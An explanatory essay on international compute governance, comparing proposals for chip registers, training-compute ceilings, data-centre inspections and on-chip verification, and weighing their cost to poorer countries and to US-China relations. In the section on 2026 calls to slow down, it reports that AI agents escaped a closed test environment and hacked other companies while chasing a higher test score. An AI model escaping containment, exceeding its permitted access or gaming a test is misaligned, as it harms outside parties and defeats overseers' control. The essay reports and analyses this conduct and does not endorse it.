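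Even a small gap matters. The Megaspeed dispute concerned 50,000 Nvidia chips. At 40% of full speed, 50,000 H100s would take about 14 hours to do 10^24 operations, the most anyone could use to train a model under the strictest of these proposals.

Put together, the proposals would add these duties to the existing ones:

| Firm | New duty | Nearest thing in force |
|---|---|---|
| ASML and other toolmakers | Sell only to countries likely to accept inspection | Dutch and American limits on sales to China |
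| TSMC and other factories | Report every AI chip, perhaps within a quota, and supply only monitored data centres | Checks on orders that might be restricted AI chips |
| Nvidia and other designers | Give each chip an identity and build in checks on its location and use | Nvidia's tracking software for foreign neoclouds |
| Clouds and other chip owners | Declare their data centres and show inspectors what the chips are doing | Checks for large Chinese customers |

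Inspectors in a data centre would mainly need to distinguish training from "inference", which means running a finished model, because the proposals restrict large training runs but let people keep using existing AI. If a country expelled the inspectors, chip factories would stop supplying it. It could still use the chips it had, unless they needed a regularly renewed licence to work.

### Three versions of the plan

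*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called a "Compute Pause Button". One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The paper compares the system to income tax, where a government sets the rate, employers withhold the tax before paying wages, and auditors look for cheats afterwards. For chips, the rules would be production quotas and a ceiling on training. Customer checks and chips that stop after a fixed number of operations would prevent most violations. Audits would find others, which regulators would punish with fines and seizures.

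One proposal gives 10^25 operations as the kind of ceiling regulators have in mind and calls for an expert panel to keep revising it. The panel would run a broad set of tests on new models. If a model matched the previous best with a third of the compute, for instance, the panel would have a reason to lower the ceiling.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, goes much further. Its leaders believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all mental work, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop that, for decades if necessary. It sets three levels:

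- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train freely.

The ban would apply to training runs at a tenth of the EU's computing threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would let its owners keep running it but prevent anyone from training another model on that scale.

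Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of full speed, they do about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. Someone hiding 16 chips would therefore need about five years to complete a training run large enough to be banned, but only 18 days for one large enough to require approval.

Better algorithms would undermine this arithmetic, as they do the legal thresholds, so the draft also bans research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues use the slow rate of progress, at which a run of 10^24 operations could in five years achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed sevenfold. The treaty's inspectors would interview researchers and rely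 on whistleblowers, which the group thinks is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council, which other powerful countries could join later. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before someone elsewhere caught up.

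In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who helped write that draft, takes its design as given and asks how governments might lose the ability to carry it out. He thinks they must act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Once trained, the model may be only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no developer can prove to a rival country that it has deleted every copy.

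| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | *The Closing Window* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | A ceiling that experts revise | A ban above 10^24, with approval needed above 10^22 | Leaves the number open |
| Inspection | Audits of supply chains and computing records | Inspectors in data centres, plus each country's own intelligence | Inspectors from rival countries |
| Penalties | Fines and seizure of chips | Diplomacy and sanctions, then unspecified means of disruption | Economic pressure, with military force in extreme cases |

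If countries didn't trust the monitoring technology, Barnett would, as a last resort, have them switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be very expensive, because nobody could use the chips for ordinary work either. Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

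For now, Barnett recommends more modest steps. Governments should find out where existing chips are, require location checks that owners cannot turn off, and encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of owning chips. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their largest data centres are. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution at any time, but these steps are fairly cheap, and finding smuggled chips would help enforce export controls anyway.

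All three plans depend on training being the dangerous part. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control inference too. If Amodei is right, limiting training may already not be enough, and inspectors would also need to know what the running models were working on.

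### Which tools exist

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 measures by how close they were to practical use. Some have easier and harder versions, so they appear in more than one row.

| Readiness | Measures |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, recognising training in cooperative data centres, power readings, customs data, inspections, closing cloud accounts, export controls, reports by developers |
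| Near-term: needs engineering but no new science | Customer identity checks, location checks by signal delay, a chip register, recognising training when the customer tries to hide it, limits on cluster size, fuller controls on factories and their suppliers |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, sealed processors that vouch for a chip's work, off-switches |
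| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve with cryptographic keys, chips that cannot join large clusters |

These are one engineer's judgements of the published literature, and they are already slightly out of date. Since April, Nvidia has made location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds, and BIS has given foreign data centres a reason to identify their large Chinese customers. So two near-term measures came into partial use within eight months, both to enforce export controls.

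The measures that would help a treaty most still need research. One example is counting the operations a chip performs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how much arithmetic it does, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's software. A more secure design puts a second processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip and destroys its secret keys if anyone breaks in. Its designers think a highly secure version could take several years to develop.

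Ansari argues that such chips don't have to be unbreakable. A government laboratory could cut one open and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. The chips only need to make tampering cost a company more than obeying the rule, and to ensure that tampering by a government leaves marks inspectors can find. He worries more about a government hiding a back door in the design or at the factory, because every chip would then have it.

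If work on on-chip measures started now, they would be common between about mid-2032 and late 2034 at the pace Aarne and colleagues expected. Ansari guesses that chipmaking could spread to enough countries to weaken governments' leverage by about 2032, or by 2036 if things go well. That leaves little room for delay. Developers may also get better at spreading training across many smaller sites, which would weaken any system built around large ones.

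A treaty could start before new chips are available, because physical inspection is usable now. Ansari rates it a strong fit for a treaty. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous access to the machines and add on-chip checks later. Until then, the treaty would need more inspectors and expose more commercial and military secrets.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,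 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

The letter, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The request doesn't call for an actual slowdown or mention chipmakers or cloud providers.

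The Institute for Progress (IFP) responded with more specific recommendations. It wants the United States to use its existing AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and it wants countries with national AI institutes to work together to build the technical skills this requires.

Amodei's September essay put coordination with authoritarian governments third, after outside evaluators inside AI companies and cooperation among democracies, and he acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify. He had suggested two ways to set the pace of AI development: limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, or blocking models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that by November he preferred to block models. A government agency could then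 stop a training run, even of a model that a company meant to use only internally. Parekh, who writes about technology for investors, points out that a limit on ability, unlike a cap on compute, does not directly reduce demand for chips.

Amodei's plan involves chip companies only in relation to other countries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the bills Amodei supports as the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. None would make Nvidia or a cloud company refuse an American developer. Amodei's five principles for a new law deal with AI developers and those who test or regulate them. He would therefore use chip supply to hold China back, and a regulator to slow American companies by judging their models.

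No government appears to have adopted a binding limit on how much compute anyone may use for training, and no two governments appear to have agreed to inspect each other's AI chips. Companies have taken some voluntary steps. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Neither company needed a chip supplier to enforce its decision, and either could reverse it.

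### Concentrated power

An organisation that knows where all the chips are, approves training runs and can cut off a country's supply would be very powerful. Officials could use that power to deny computing to critics or to favour a national champion. Governments would also track AI researchers and question them about their work. Under MIRI's draft, the governments of the United States and China would be in charge.

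Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, shared control and transparency. They note that the American government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

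Karpf, who doesn't want the AI industry to police itself, would probably share their worry about private power. But their reply works only if superintelligence is fairly close and its owners can control it. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close will see surveillance that is sure to happen in return for a speculative benefit. MIRI itself doubts that anyone could control superintelligence, so its real argument for accepting the risk of tyranny is that the alternative could be extinction.

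Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject an off-switch that one government controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for international chip controls, works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. One proposal would require all or most of a chosen group of governments to approve certain uses of the chips, but nobody has worked out the details.

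### Lawful uses

Most AI training is harmless, and a low limit would restrict much of it. A training run of 10^22 operations costs about $13,000 if an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, as Heim and Koessler assumed, and runs at 40% of full speed. MIRI's draft would require government approval for projects that a university department could pay for from its ordinary budget. Its absolute ban would begin at runs costing about $1.3 million.

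MIRI answers that people could keep using existing models, and that the agreement would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. This would protect today's users better than future ones. For example, a hospital could keep its current assistant but might wait decades for a better general model. MIRI accepts this drawback because nobody can tell in advance how much training produces a dangerous system. For those who consider the danger remote, a ceiling closer to 10^25 would do less harm, though it would leave less margin for error.

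### Poorer countries

Most countries have few AI chips or none. Ansari cites research that divides them into a "Compute South", which is poorly placed to influence how AI develops, and a "Compute Desert", which has little prospect of gaining any influence through chips. A worldwide limit could make this ranking permanent, because countries with large data centres would keep them while the others would need permission to catch up.

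Scher and colleagues suggest giving member countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. *The Closing Window* favours renting computing power from a few large providers, since that keeps the chips together. Renting is often cheaper for a small country than building a data centre, but the provider or its government could end the service in a dispute. A fairer version would guarantee access by treaty and give small countries a say in the rules. The MIRI draft leaves the decisions to the United States, China and any other powerful states they admit.

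### Would China accept it?

The tools now in use were built to keep chips from China, which would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia or BIS as a neutral inspector. The United States would also need production records from SMIC and Huawei, because a register that left out Chinese chips would be useless.

MIRI proposes that each country verify the other's compliance independently, so that neither has to trust a shared agency. This would require giving Chinese inspectors access to American data centres, which no administration has come close to offering. The START comparison is also weaker here than Barnett suggests, because the two nuclear powers had arsenals of similar size, whereas American companies have roughly ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead.

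Supply is another source of conflict. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chipmaking concentrated and denying equipment to countries unlikely to accept inspection, so that governments can track new chips. China would have to agree to remain dependent on foreign factories or get its own factories accepted into the system. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own chip industry. China could accept inspections and provide production records in return for a guaranteed supply of chips, which is more than the current controls offer it.

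Amodei wants to pursue a safety agreement with China while "holding the line on export controls". He credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. A hotline requires no inspectors, and each government decides what to report.
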